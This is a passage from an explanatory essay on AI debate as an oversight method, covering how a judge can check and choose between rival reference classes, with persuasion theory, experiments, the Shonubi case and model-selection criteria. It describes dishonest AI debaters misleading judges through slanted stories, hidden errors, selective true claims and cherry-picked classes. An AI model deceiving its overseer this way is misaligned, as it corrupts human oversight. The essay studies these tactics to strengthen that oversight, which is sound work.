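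New data can expose this kind of reading. When *Good to Great* came out, the claim that its companies had made a lasting leap fitted their share prices eight times better than the claim that nothing had changed. With the later years included, it fits 25% worse. A judge can apply the same test to cases the debater hadn't seen when he chose his reference class, if any exist.

### How fit limits persuasion

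A persuader can't make an audience believe just anything, because readings that move beliefs a long way fit badly. This follows from Bayes' rule:

new belief in *s* = prior(*s*) × P(data | *s*, model) / fit

The probability in the middle is at most 1, so the new belief is at most the prior divided by the fit. A reading that doubles someone's belief in a state therefore has a fit of at most 1/2, and one that multiplies it by ten has a fit of at most 1/10. Schwartzstein and Sunderam define movement as the largest factor by which belief in any state rises, and show that the best available fit is exactly 1 divided by movement.

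They illustrate this with Pat, who is deciding whether to invest in a managed fund. He thinks 20% of such funds are good and will invest if he becomes at least 50% sure that this one is. The fund had high returns last year. Pat thinks 75% of good funds and 25% of bad funds have high returns in a given year, so his own reading has a fit of 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%. This reading raises his belief that the fund is good to 43%, which isn't enough for him to invest.

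A broker could tell Pat that all good funds have high returns and no bad funds do. Believing this story would make Pat certain that the fund is good, but he rejects it because its fit is only 20%. The broker does better with a more modest story, in which all good funds have high returns and 18.75% of bad funds do too. Its fit matches Pat's 35%, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that the persuader wins ties, so Pat's belief that the fund is good rises to 57% and he invests. If he had started out believing that only 10% of funds were good, no story could have raised his belief above 33%.

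### What competition does

In this theory, adding a second persuader with the opposite aim brings the audience back to what it believed at the start, not to the truth. Suppose a persuader says that the data were bound to turn out this way whatever the state of the world. His reading has a perfect fit of 1 and gives the audience no reason to change its mind. If one side moves the investor's estimate above the prior, the other side can win with a reading that fits better and moves it back. The only stable outcome is the prior, which is 50% in the entrepreneur example. The five companies then have no influence on the estimate, although a correct reading of them gives 57%.

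Schwartzstein and Sunderam say that competition "neutralizes the data". In a trial, jurors would reach the same verdict as they would have without the disputed evidence. The full result holds only if the audience is willing to consider every possible reading of the data. If it will accept only some readings, the data keep part of their influence, and facts that can be read only one way keep all of it. The order of speaking can also matter. In one version of the trial, the prosecutor speaks first and persuades the jury so thoroughly that the defence cannot change its mind with any later story.

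In theory, an honest persuader can do worse by telling the truth than by telling an inaccurate story. Suppose the investor will consider any interpretation of the record. If the persuader argues for the true one, that a single rate applies throughout, her opponent can raise the investor's estimate to 99%. If she instead tells an inaccurate story that leads to the correct estimate of 57% but fits the record 29 times better than the truth does, her opponent can raise it only to 76%. In AI debate, a debater who admits that part of a record is luck could be at a disadvantage against one who explains all of it.

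### An experiment on persuasion with shared data

*Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) tested the theory on people recruited online. An investor and an advisor both saw whether a fictional company had succeeded or failed in each of the past ten years. They knew that it had changed its chief executive once, and that its success rate was different before and after the change. The advisor sent the investor a message giving a year for the change and a success rate for each period. The investor then estimated the rate after the change, and a closer estimate gave a better chance of a bonus.

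A third of the advisors did better if the investor's estimate was high, a third if it was low, and a third if it was accurate. Investors knew about the three types but not which type their advisor was. In one version, the advisor knew the true year and rates. In another, the advisor knew only what the investor knew, and the investor was aware of this. Each version had 180 investors and 180 advisors, who played ten rounds.

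When advisors knew the truth, those who wanted high estimates raised investors' estimates by 5.1 percentage points compared with advisors who wanted accurate ones, and those who wanted low estimates reduced them by 6.4 points. When advisors had no extra information, the effects were 4.0 and 5.6 points. The second result is more striking because investors knew that these advisors could offer only an interpretation of data the investors already had. The effects are modest, though, and much smaller than the shift a debater seeks when trying to move a judge from 15% to 60%.

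The advisors behaved much as the theory predicts. Those who wanted a high estimate claimed a high new rate and a low old rate, which helped their story match the record. The year they chose for the supposed change worked like a debater's choice of time window, and it seems to have affected investors separately from the rates. Investors gave more weight to the years after that change, even after accounting for their general tendency to favor recent years. Barron and Fries suggest that an investor may reject an advisor's figure and still adopt his way of dividing up the data. A judge might likewise reject a debater's 80% but still treat the contractor's last five projects as the ones that matter.

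### The effect of a competing story

In five more rounds, investors received one message from a human advisor and one from a computer program, and had to choose the one with the more accurate new rate. In the first of these rounds, the program always sent the true year and rates, and investors chose the human's message 49% of the time, about what guessing would produce. Some of the human advisors were trying to be accurate, so this figure doesn't measure how often slanted stories succeeded.

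In the other four rounds, the program always gave the true new rate, but Barron and Fries varied the rest of its message. Sometimes the year and old rate fitted the record as well as possible, and sometimes the program picked them at random. Investors chose the program's message 7.8 percentage points more often when it fitted well. The human advisors saw the program's message before writing their own. When it fitted better, they slanted their claims less and sent stories that also fitted better.

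Having to compete with a well-fitting story therefore restrained the advisors. But the program was always right about the new rate. The experiment also didn't test the prediction that two opposed persuaders cancel out the data, because no investor heard one advisor push for a high estimate and another for a low one.

Another treatment tested whether hearing reasons helps, by showing some investors an advisor's whole message and others only the new rate he claimed. On average, the explanation did not change how close investors came to the advisor's claim. A badly fitting explanation made the claim less persuasive, and a well-fitting one was more persuasive than a badly fitting one. If a judge asks a debater to justify his reference class, she may catch a clumsy choice, but a skilful debater will have a justification that fits.

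### Which protections worked

Barron and Fries tried three ways to protect investors, each in the version where advisors knew the truth. Without any protection, investors whose advisors wanted high or low estimates were wrong by 15.3 percentage points on average.

| Protection | Change in average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Telling investors what their advisor wanted | −0.7 |
| Asking investors for their own reading of the record first | +0.5 |
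| Hiding the company's record from the advisor | −0.1 |

None of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. Telling investors what their advisor wanted did make them more sceptical, but also of the roughly 30% of slanted advisors' messages that were true. The estimates imply that disclosure reduced the error by about 1.6 points when the advisor had lied and increased it by 2.4 points when he hadn't. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, but the increase alone was not.

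Hiding the record may have failed because the advisor still knew the true rates and could roughly guess the record. A debater who must choose a class without knowing its rate might be less persuasive.

In *Narrative Persuasion 3*, Barron and Fries (2025) registered a follow-up in which advisors have no extra information. One group of investors learns what the advisor wants, and another also gets an explicit warning that advisors with a conflict of interest may slant their messages. Barron and Fries planned groups large enough to detect a fall of 2.7 points from the earlier average effect of 4.8.

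### Where AI debate differs

Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that the audience sees all the data. A judge in an AI debate may see only the figures the debaters cite, so the debaters can choose which data to show her as well as how to interpret it. If neither debater mentions the five abandoned projects, she has no reason to wonder how they affect the contractor's record.

Persuaders in the theory can defeat a story only by offering one that fits better, but a debater can also attack the story directly, for example by pointing out that his opponent chose where to divide the contractor's record after seeing the results. The theory assumes that audiences overlook this freedom to tailor a story, but in a debate the other side has an incentive to point it out.

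The judge already knows what each debater wants, so disclosing their incentives adds nothing. Being more suspicious of both doesn't solve the problem either. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that audiences who demand a better fit from biased persuaders tend to respond less to all data and can still be misled. It is more useful for her to question a particular choice, such as where a time window starts.

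The most important difference is that debaters over reference classes can dispute the prior. The broker can't talk Pat out of his starting belief that 20% of funds are good, which limits how far any story can move him. But that 20% is itself a base rate, taken from the past returns of all funds. In a debate over reference classes, the broker would reply that this is a technology fund, and that 45% of those are good. Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that if a persuader could choose the prior as well as the model, she could make a sufficiently open-minded audience believe anything. Even if the two debaters' arguments cancel out, the judge is left with the rate she started from. If one judge starts from the 30% for all public projects and another from this contractor's 60%, they could hear the same debate about the tunnel and reach opposite verdicts.

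## Checking the counts behind a cited base rate

Whichever base rate the judge starts from, she needs to know that the counts behind it are correct. If the debaters disagree about a total, they can lead her to the record they disagree about, but only if they are counting the same things.

### What a debater has to state

"60% of this contractor's projects opened on time" is too vague to check. A debater can make it checkable by stating six things, which for this figure might be:

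- Membership rule: every public project for which this contractor held the main construction contract.
- Period: projects whose first announced opening date fell between 2005 and 2024.
- Source: the national register of public works, in the version published on a stated date.
- Outcome definition: the project opened to the public on or before the first date announced.
- Numerator: 12 projects.
- Denominator: 20 projects.

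The count depends on which dates define the period. If the debater counts projects that opened between 2005 and 2024, he leaves out any that missed their announced opening date and are still under construction. A period based on announced opening dates includes these late projects.

The numerator and denominator show how much evidence supports the rate, since 60% could mean 3 projects out of 5 or 240 out of 400. Naming the source keeps the debaters from unknowingly relying on different data when the contractor's website and the national register give different opening dates for the same project.

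### Checking a total by halving it

Irving and colleagues describe a way to check a total that is too large for the judge to count. Their example is the number of primes below some enormous number *x*. A computer can quickly test whether any one number is prime, but there are far too many numbers to test them all. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice states how many primes there are below *x*, and how many of them are below *x*/2. Subtraction gives the number in the upper half.
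2. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must also be wrong. Bob says which half he disputes.
3. Alice splits that half in two and gives a figure for each part, and Bob again picks one.
4. They continue until the range contains a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

Until the last step, the judge only has to add and subtract. If Alice's total was right and she keeps giving correct figures, Bob cannot win.

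The same method works for the claim that 120 of the 400 public projects opened on time. Suppose that, unlike in the original example, the Yes debater counted project 137 as on time when it opened late, so the true total is 119. The No debater disputes the claimed total.

| Round | Disputed projects | Yes's totals for the two halves | Half that No disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–400 (120 on time) | 63 and 57 | 1–200 |
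| 2 | 1–200 (63) | 30 and 33 | 101–200 |
| 3 | 101–200 (33) | 18 and 15 | 101–150 |
| 4 | 101–150 (18) | 8 and 10 | 126–150 |
| 5 | 126–150 (10) | 6 and 4 | 126–138 |
| 6 | 126–138 (6) | 2 and 4 | 133–138 |
| 7 | 133–138 (4) | 1 and 3 | 136–138 |
| 8 | 136–138 (3) | 2 and 1 | 136–137 |
| 9 | 136–137 (2) | 1 and 1 | 137 |

In each round, the judge checks that the two figures add up to the disputed total. After nine rounds, she reads the file on project 137 and sees that the project opened late. She has found one error among 400 projects by reading only that file. Nine rounds are enough for any list of up to 512 items, and 20 are enough for about a million.

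*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies a shorter method called cross-examination. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, and the other points to one wrong step. The Yes debater would write 400 lines, each giving a project's outcome and the running total. Line 136 would read "on time, 42 so far" and line 137 "on time, 43 so far". The No debater would point to line 137, and the judge would check only that line.

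Picking one line out of 400 takes nine yes-or-no choices, the same as the number of halving rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the judge's effort by how many such bits of information she has to read. They prove that for any problem a debate can efficiently decide, this number needs to grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size. For 400 projects, the written list is probably better, because an AI debater can produce it quickly and either side can use it to count other reference classes. Halving is more useful when the list is too long to write out.

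### When the other debater can't find the error

Both methods assume that the No debater knows where the error is. To pick the half that contains the error in round 1, he needs the true count for at least 200 projects. If he hasn't read the files and picks halves by tossing a coin, his chance of reaching project 137 is 1 in 512. This is a simple case of the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater makes a false argument and his opponent can't find the flaw with a reasonable amount of work.

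*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows how random sampling can help check a count. In its example, the judge will accept a claim if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice says two-thirds of them do. If no more than half do, she must have misreported at least one-sixth of all the papers (2/3 − 1/2). Bob draws a paper at random from those she listed as supporting the claim. The chance that she misreported it is then at least (1/6) / (2/3), or 1 in 4. After ten independent draws, he has at least a 94% chance of having found an error, even if he didn't know beforehand where the errors were.

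Sampling is good at finding errors when it would take many of them to overturn a claim, but it works badly when the margin is thin. If Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misreported paper would overturn her majority, so Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* therefore lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Li and colleagues think this is a natural restriction when each step relies on fuzzy human judgement.

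In a Yes-or-No debate about the tunnel, an error in a count matters most if correcting it would remove a majority. The Yes debater counts 12 of the contractor's 20 projects as on time, and at least two of those 12 would have to be errors for the share to fall to half. If two were, a judge who read five of the 12 files at random would have a 68% chance of finding at least one. The No debater's claim that most rail tunnels opened late would lose its majority only if at least 14 of the 34 late tunnels were errors, and then reading five files at random would give her a 94% chance of finding one. Reading five files from each class without finding an error would therefore give her more confidence in the No debater's majority than in the Yes debater's, but it wouldn't tell her which class is the better guide to the new tunnel.

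Sampling also becomes less effective if a single file is too complicated to judge directly. If the debaters have to break it down into further claims, with another 1-in-4 chance of picking a false one, the overall chance falls to 1 in 16. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if its only information about human judgements is the answers people give.

### What the checks presuppose

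The prime-counting method starts with a fixed list, the whole numbers up to *x*, but a debater who compiles a list of projects can leave some out even if every line on it is correct. His opponent can expose this by naming a missing project that satisfies the membership rule, and the judge again has only one file to read. But if the rule says "projects this contractor finished", the five abandoned projects from the earlier example don't belong on the list. The count of 12 out of 20 is then correct, and the opponent has to argue instead that the class is a poor one.

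People also have to be able to apply the membership rule case by case. "Rail tunnel" will usually pass this test, but "comparable project" won't. Neither will the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, which the forum member taw said had a success rate of 0%. Nobody has a complete list of such beliefs, and people could disagree about almost any entry. A judge can treat that 0% as an analogy, but she shouldn't treat it as a count.

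Irving and colleagues add that the judge must understand how the debaters divide the list. A group described as "projects 101 to 150 in the register" is clear enough, but one described as "projects with similar management problems" would start a new argument at each split.

The final check must also be right, because it decides the whole dispute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) extends its guarantees to human answers that vary at random, but leaves open what happens if the human is wrong about some questions. A dishonest debater could exploit this by steering the dispute towards a confusing file. Suppose a tunnel gave free rides for one day before its deadline and began regular service a month later. A judge who hasn't settled what "opened to the public" means could easily decide the whole count on the wrong definition.

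### An experiment with a few fact-checks

A judge who can check only a few facts may do worse than one who can check none. Joey Marcellino reported this in *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* (April 2026), based on an informal experiment with debates about invented worlds. The evidence is indirect here because the debates weren't forecasts and didn't depend on base rates.

Marcellino used an AI model to write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them. Each question came with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened an alliance's economy compared with its rival's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. One copy argued for the correct answer and the other for the wrong one, and each made three statements.

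Only the debaters could read the description of the world, but the judge could ask another copy of the 70B model whether the text supported a particular statement. This fact-checker could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The judge was either the same 70B model or a much smaller one, Llama 3 8B. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Questions the judge could ask | 70B judge | 8B judge |
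|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

For the 70B judge, a single question raised the number of wrong verdicts from 6 to 28 out of 318. The 8B judge's increase from 59 to 68 could be chance, though the increase to 83 with two questions is harder to attribute to chance. When Marcellino allowed the 70B judge 20 questions, it made no mistakes in 39 debates, but its error rate without questions would also predict fewer than one mistake in that many debates.

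Marcellino read the debates that a judge got right when it didn't ask questions but wrong when it did, and found two main causes. In about 60% of these cases for the 70B judge, the judge asked about a true or roughly true claim by the honest debater, and the fact-checker said it was false. For example, the judge asked whether one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text stated that the party had paid but didn't mention a dispute. The fact-checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable.

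The other cause accounted for about 80% of the 8B judge's cases. The judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The fact-checker correctly confirmed it, and the judge then trusted the dishonest debater's whole argument.

Marcellino sees the false denials more as a flaw in the experiment's design than as a deep problem with debate. A better fact-checker might remove many of them. Misplaced trust after a correct check was less common with the larger judge, so it may be rarer still with more capable judges. But Marcellino points out that people also draw mistaken conclusions from fact-checks.

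This is one informal study with small models. The 70B judge was already right 98% of the time without any checks, so the checks could not help it much. Experiments with other judges and kinds of question show more fully how well judges do. Still, the 8B judge's mistake is easy to make in a debate over reference classes, where both sides can usually cite correct figures.

### Recording accuracy and relevance separately

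Suppose the judge in the tunnel debate has time to check only one figure and chooses the Yes debater's. She confirms that 12 of the contractor's 20 projects opened on time, so the Yes debater now seems more reliable than the No debater, whose 6 out of 40 is unchecked. But the No debater's figure is also correct, and if she had checked that one instead, the No debater would have seemed more reliable. She should either check both figures or give neither debater credit for having a figure confirmed.

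Confirming a count does not show that the class is relevant. A debater who tries a hundred classes and cites the most favourable one would pass every check described above. Li and colleagues say that an AI system doing research should avoid this practice even if nobody tells it to.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines a related gap in a formal model of debate. Even when the rules require accurate statements, a debater can choose which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. The paper shows that a debater can use this freedom to convey extra information to the judge without hurting its chance of winning, so checking each statement leaves part of the debater's influence unchecked. The paper is mainly concerned with what else a debate may convey when its verdict is correct, and it doesn't show that selective figures produce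 wrong verdicts.

A judge can guard against the 8B judge's mistake by recording two findings for each figure:

| Figure | Is the count correct? | Is the class relevant to this tunnel? |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's projects: 12 of 20 | Yes | Undecided: 17 of the 20 were not tunnels |
| Rail tunnels: 6 of 40 | Yes | Undecided: other contractors built 37 of the 40 |

If a count is wrong, the judge can correct or discard it before considering whether the reference class is relevant. If the count is right, the debater still has to give her a reason to use that class, and she can compare his reason with the one given for the rival class.

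## Choosing between two rival reference classes

A judge who has confirmed both counts in the tunnel debate still has to compare the arguments for using the contractor's record with those for using the record of rail tunnels. Courts face similar choices. In one American case, a judge had to estimate how much heroin a smuggler had carried on trips that nobody had seen.

### The sentencing of Charles Shonubi

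In December 1991, customs officers at JFK Airport in New York stopped Charles Shonubi, who had flown in from Lagos. Over the next two days he passed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin, and a jury later convicted him of importing it. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that Shonubi had made seven earlier smuggling trips.

Federal guidelines based the sentence on the total weight of the drugs, including drugs from crimes the defendant had not been convicted of. In *United States v. Shonubi*, the appeal judge, Newman (1997), gives a range of 78 to 97 months for 427.4 grams and 151 to 188 months for 3 to 10 kilograms. Weinstein assumed that all eight trips had been like the last one and sentenced Shonubi to 151 months.

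The appeals court sent the case back and asked for "specific evidence", such as drug records or admissions. Weinstein then heard from statisticians on both sides and from two experts he had appointed. He also obtained records of 117 other Nigerians arrested at JFK with swallowed heroin during the period of Shonubi's trips. The table shows how far the estimates differed.

| Method | Heroin carried on all eight trips |
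|---|---|
| Multiply Shonubi's last load by eight | 3,419 g |
| Government expert: draw seven loads at random from the 117 couriers, 100,000 times, and add Shonubi's last load | 75% chance of more than 3,140 g |
| Court's experts: loads rise steadily from the smallest among the 117 to Shonubi's last | 1,930 g |
| Court's experts: the same, but with a slower rise | 1,479 g |
| Weinstein: multiply a low estimate for each trip by the chance that Shonubi was carrying heroin | 2,110 g |

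The government's expert and the court's experts used the same 117 records but disagreed about whether Shonubi's early trips were like a typical courier's or a beginner's. One of the court's experts had put a pound of powdered sugar into 103 balloons, thought about swallowing them, and concluded that couriers learn to carry more. Weinstein also asked his fellow judges, who rated this idea 2.4 on a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (likely). They gave 4.3 to the idea that couriers carry close to their maximum from the start.

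All 117 couriers had been caught, while Shonubi had got through seven times. If heavily loaded couriers were easier to catch, the records would overstate his earlier loads. The defence's statistician, Michael Finkelstein, contrasted this kind of inference with the way a chemist had weighed the heroin from the last trip. The chemist had picked four of the 103 balloons at random, but the observed smuggling trips were not a random sample, so whatever led to their discovery might also be related to the amounts carried.

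Weinstein settled on 1 to 3 kilograms. With an increase for perjury, this gave the same sentencing range as before, and he imposed 151 months again. The appeal court overturned the sentence a second time in January 1997. Newman accepted that the records arguably gave some basis for an estimate, but they covered 117 other people, and the court wanted evidence of Shonubi's own conduct. It told Weinstein to count only the 427.4 grams. He reduced the sentence that May, according to Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Shonubi* (1997).

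The appeal court never decided which class was best. It could refuse all of them because it could fall back on the amount the jury had convicted the defendant of carrying. The judge of a debate has to name a winner, so if she refuses to use any base rate, she has to decide on other grounds.

### Cheng's proposal

The law professor Edward Cheng thinks courts can usually do better than this. His paper *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (2009) gives the example of a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants her normal risk to look low, so she compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The company that caused the spill points out that she smokes.

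A jury would reject a class like "women who own blue handbags, like sushi, and drive a red sedan", but lawyers know this and offer only plausible classes, which the jury's intuition is not much help in choosing between. Ron Allen and Mike Pardo, two other legal scholars, concluded that the choice depends on argument and judgement. Cheng replies that if they are right, statistics have not made the decision any more objective.

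Cheng proposes treating each reference class as a statistical model. Suppose someone wants to predict students' grades from the hours they study. A straight line through the data may miss a real bend. A wiggly curve will pass closer to every point, but some of its wiggles are due to chance, so it will do worse on new students. A class that is too broad is like the straight line, and one that is too narrow is like the wiggly curve. Statisticians have formulas for balancing these two errors, and Cheng says courts can use them to compare reference classes.

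One of these formulas is the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *L* is the probability the model gives to the outcomes that occurred, and *k* is the number of rates the model estimates from the data. Lower scores are better. A model usually fits new data less well than the data used to build it, and adding 2 to the score for each estimated rate corrects for this.

Cheng admits that nobody knows how to find the single best model of anything. He thinks courts don't need to, because they only have to decide which of the parties' classes is better. A judge in an AI debate has the same task, so his proposal seems to suit her.

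### The tunnel debate scored by AIC

To use AIC, the judge has to turn each debater's class into a model of all 400 projects. The No debater's model divides them into rail tunnels and everything else, and the Yes debater's divides them into this contractor's projects and everyone else's. Each model gives every project in a group the same forecast. Höltgen points out that for a group's forecasts to add up to its number of successes, each forecast has to equal the group's base rate.

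If all 400 projects form one group with a rate of 30%, ln *L* is 120 × ln 0.3 + 280 × ln 0.7, or −244.3. The AIC is then 2 + 488.7 = 490.7. The other rows of the table come from the same calculation.

| How the model groups the 400 projects | Rates | AIC | Forecast for the new tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together (120 of 400) | 1 | 490.7 | 30% |
| Rail tunnels (6 of 40); others (114 of 360) | 2 | 487.3 | 15% |
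| This contractor's projects (12 of 20); others (108 of 380) | 2 | 484.6 | 60% |
| This contractor's tunnels (1 of 3); other tunnels (5 of 37); this contractor's other projects (11 of 17); the rest (103 of 343) | 4 | 482.4 | 33% |

Of the two classes the debaters offered, the contractor's projects score better, so a judge who followed Cheng would adopt 60% and decide for Yes. But the four-way split, which neither debater offered, scores better still, and its 33% favours No. The verdict therefore depends on which classes the debaters think to offer, and a judge who compares only those may choose the better of two poor models.

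The No debater has a good reason to offer the four-way split once he sees that he is losing. If the rules let him, though, Yes can reply in kind. The four-way split spends a whole rate on three projects, so a model can improve its score by putting those three somewhere else:

- With the contractor's other projects: AIC 481.4, forecast 60%.
- With the other rail tunnels: AIC 481.1, forecast 15%.
- With the remaining 343 projects: AIC 480.4, forecast 30%. This amounts to saying that the contractor's strengths and the difficulty of tunnels cancel out.

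Scoring the rival reference classes doesn't settle which one to use. Statisticians usually regard models within about 2 points of the best one as still in contention, and here those models give forecasts from 15% to 60%. The records give decent evidence that it matters who builds a project and whether it is a tunnel. They give very little evidence about what happens when this contractor builds a tunnel, because it has built only three.

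AIC can also favor a model because it fits projects unlike the one being debated. The Yes debater's model beats the No debater's mainly because of the contractor's 17 projects that were not tunnels. Of these, 65% opened on time, and Yes's model gave each a 60% chance of doing so, while No's gave each 32%. No's model does slightly better on the three projects most like the new one. Its rate of 15% gives the observed sequence of one success and two failures a probability of 10.8%, compared with 9.6% under Yes's rate of 60%.

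Yes's lead is also fragile. If two of the contractor's on-time stations or bridges had opened late, No's model would have won 484.2 to 485.4.

The ranking can change under another criterion, such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC adds ln *n* to the score for each rate, where *n* is the number of cases, so with 400 projects each rate adds about 6 points instead of 2. Of the four models in the table, the contractor split moves from second place to first, with a score of 492.5, and the four-way split drops from first to last, with 498.4. A debater who may choose the criterion after seeing the scores can pick the one that favors their side, so the judge should name the criterion before anyone calculates the scores.

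She also needs one set of records that covers both classes. AIC compares how well two models predict the same outcomes, so she can't use it to compare a contractor's record from one country with a tunnel record from another unless someone merges the two records.

### Classes found by searching

AIC's penalty for complexity does not protect the judge from a debater who has tried many reference classes. *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection* warns that criteria like AIC can mislead if people build models after seeing the data, or add candidates without a positive reason for considering them. In either case, the penalty can't make up for the overfitting.

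In the earlier example of a hundred irrelevant features, a debater who tries a hundred random groups of ten projects will almost certainly find one in which at least six opened on time. Splitting off a group with exactly six gives an AIC of 488.7, which is better than the 490.7 for no split. He also has about a 60% chance of finding a group with seven or more. A group with seven scores 485.7, which is better than the score for rail tunnels, even though the feature that defines the group has nothing to do with punctuality.

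AIC penalizes this debater for using two rates, just as it penalizes No for dividing the projects into tunnels and others, but it does not account for the ninety-nine groups he discarded. Cheng relies on the adversarial system to supply the candidate classes, but an adversary is also the person most likely to search for one that fits by chance. The judge can rely on the score only if she knows how the debater found his class, or if he had to name it before he could see the outcomes.

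### Franklin's reply

The mathematician James Franklin replied to Cheng in the same law journal with *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (2010). He calls AIC a respectable option but prefers the simpler question of which features of the case are relevant to the outcome. A feature is relevant if cases that have it tend to turn out differently from cases that don't. The right class consists of the cases that share all the relevant features.

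Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, so he belonged to the reference class of toll collectors as well as that of drug couriers. Nobody thinks toll collectors are a good guide to how much heroin he carried. Franklin explains that being a courier is relevant to the amount and working in a tollbooth isn't. People can know this from the data or from general knowledge, and he thinks claims of general knowledge should face cross-examination like any other evidence.

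Under Franklin's rule, a judge can ask debaters to show that the features defining their reference classes are relevant. A debater who proposes the class of tunnels begun in election years would have to show that election years make a difference, or explain why they would. This differs from a rule of preferring narrower classes, because Franklin wouldn't narrow a class by an irrelevant feature even if there were plenty of data.

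But in the tunnel debate, both features look relevant. Franklin would then use the class that has both, the contractor's rail tunnels, though he accepts that a class can be too small to use. His example is a Texan philosopher in a world where 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires and nobody has data on Texan philosophers. He says this problem "unfortunately is unsolved". If the two rates were close, it wouldn't matter which one we used. When they conflict, he thinks any combination of them is unreliable, and people may have to argue on other grounds about which feature matters more.

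Franklin also doubts that models predict well because they are simple. Some good methods produce complicated models but keep them from reacting too strongly to any single case. Users of these methods often check this by cross-validation, leaving out each case in turn and predicting it from the others.

The judge can do this for the contractor's three tunnels. If she forecasts each one from the other two, she gives the punctual tunnel a 0% chance of finishing on time and each late one a 50% chance. The average Brier score is 0.50, twice as bad as forecasting 50% every time. Forecasting the same tunnels from the contractor's other 19 projects gives a score of 0.33, and using the other 39 rail tunnels gives 0.27. So the class that best matches the new tunnel is the worst of the three at predicting its own members. The difference between 0.33 and 0.27 again rests on only three projects and shouldn't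 decide the debate.

Franklin concludes that statistical methods should supplement ordinary argument in court, not replace it. For the tunnel, ordinary argument would be about how construction works. This contractor's usual punctuality may carry over to tunnels if it comes from planning purchases well, but it won't if it comes from rarely having to dig.

### A single forecast and many forecasts

Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert accept that statistics can't settle a case like this. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, they distinguish assigning a probability to one event from choosing between two models that each make thousands of forecasts. They argue that with enough data, we can solve the second problem to any desired accuracy.

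Their example of the first problem is a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Ten spectators are Boy Scouts, and nine of them paid. Three are Canadians, and two of them paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in seems to be 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether we class him as a spectator, a Boy Scout or a Canadian.

In this example, the totals show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes 11, but only 10 people paid. So someone must be in both groups of payers, and that can only be Alfred. It is worth checking whether the totals in a debate determine the overlap in this way, but they usually don't. With 12 of the contractor's 20 projects and 6 of the 40 tunnels on time, anywhere from 0 to 3 of the contractor's three tunnels could have been on time.

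Having many forecasts helps because a judge can test them in groups even if she can't test a single probability. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 people a probability of some event, those probabilities imply a total number of events for the whole group and for every large subgroup. If the total for a subgroup is badly wrong, so are some of the forecasts in it.

Suppose two forecasters have passed every test of this kind that anyone has thought of but still disagree about many people. Roth and Tolbert propose using those people as a new reference class. The forecasters' predictions imply different totals for that class, so at least one forecaster must be wrong about it.

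### Reconciling two forecasters

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, turned this idea into a procedure. It goes as follows:

1. Decide how large a difference between forecasts matters, and what share of the cases is small enough to ignore.
2. Find all the cases on which the forecasters differ by more than that. Separate the ones on which the first forecaster gives the higher probability from the ones on which the second does, so that the differences don't cancel out.
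3. In each of these groups that is large enough, compare both forecasters' average forecasts with the share of cases in which the event occurred.
4. Take the forecaster with the largest error and shift all his forecasts in that group by the same amount, so that their average is right.
5. Repeat until the forecasters differ on less than the share chosen in step 1.

If two average forecasts for a group are more than 10 points apart, at least one is more than 5 points from the truth, so step 3 always finds an error. Correcting it in step 4 always improves the forecaster's overall Brier score, lowering it by *m* × *d*², where *m* is the group's share of all cases and *d* is the average error in the group. Brier scores can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

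We can try this on the tunnel debate by using the debaters' two-group models to make forecasts for all 400 projects. Suppose that differences between the forecasts matter only above 10 points, and that the judge ignores a disagreement over less than 2% of the projects.

| Projects | Opened on time | Yes's forecast | No's forecast at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
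| This contractor's tunnels (3) | 33% | 60% | 15% | 25% | 46% |
| Other tunnels (37) | 14% | 28% | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| This contractor's other projects (17) | 65% | 60% | 32% | 42% | 63% |
| The rest (343) | 30% | 28% | 32% | 32% | 32% |

In the first round, the forecasters differ by more than 10 points on 57 projects, and Yes is higher on all of them. On average, Yes gives these projects a 39.5% chance and No gives them 20.0%. Of the 57, 29.8% opened on time, so both averages are off by almost the same amount. No's error is slightly larger, so his forecasts for all 57 go up by 9.9 points.

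The two forecasters now differ only on the contractor's 20 projects. Yes's average forecast for these is exactly right, at 60%, and No's is 39%, so No's forecasts for them go up by another 21 points. After that, the forecasters are within 10 points of each other on 397 of the 400 projects. No's Brier score improves from 0.2075 to 0.2039, which is better than Yes's 0.2053.

Yes and No still differ on three projects, the contractor's rail tunnels, where Yes says 60% and No says 46%. Three projects out of 400 is under 2%, so the procedure stops there, without resolving the question the judge was asked.

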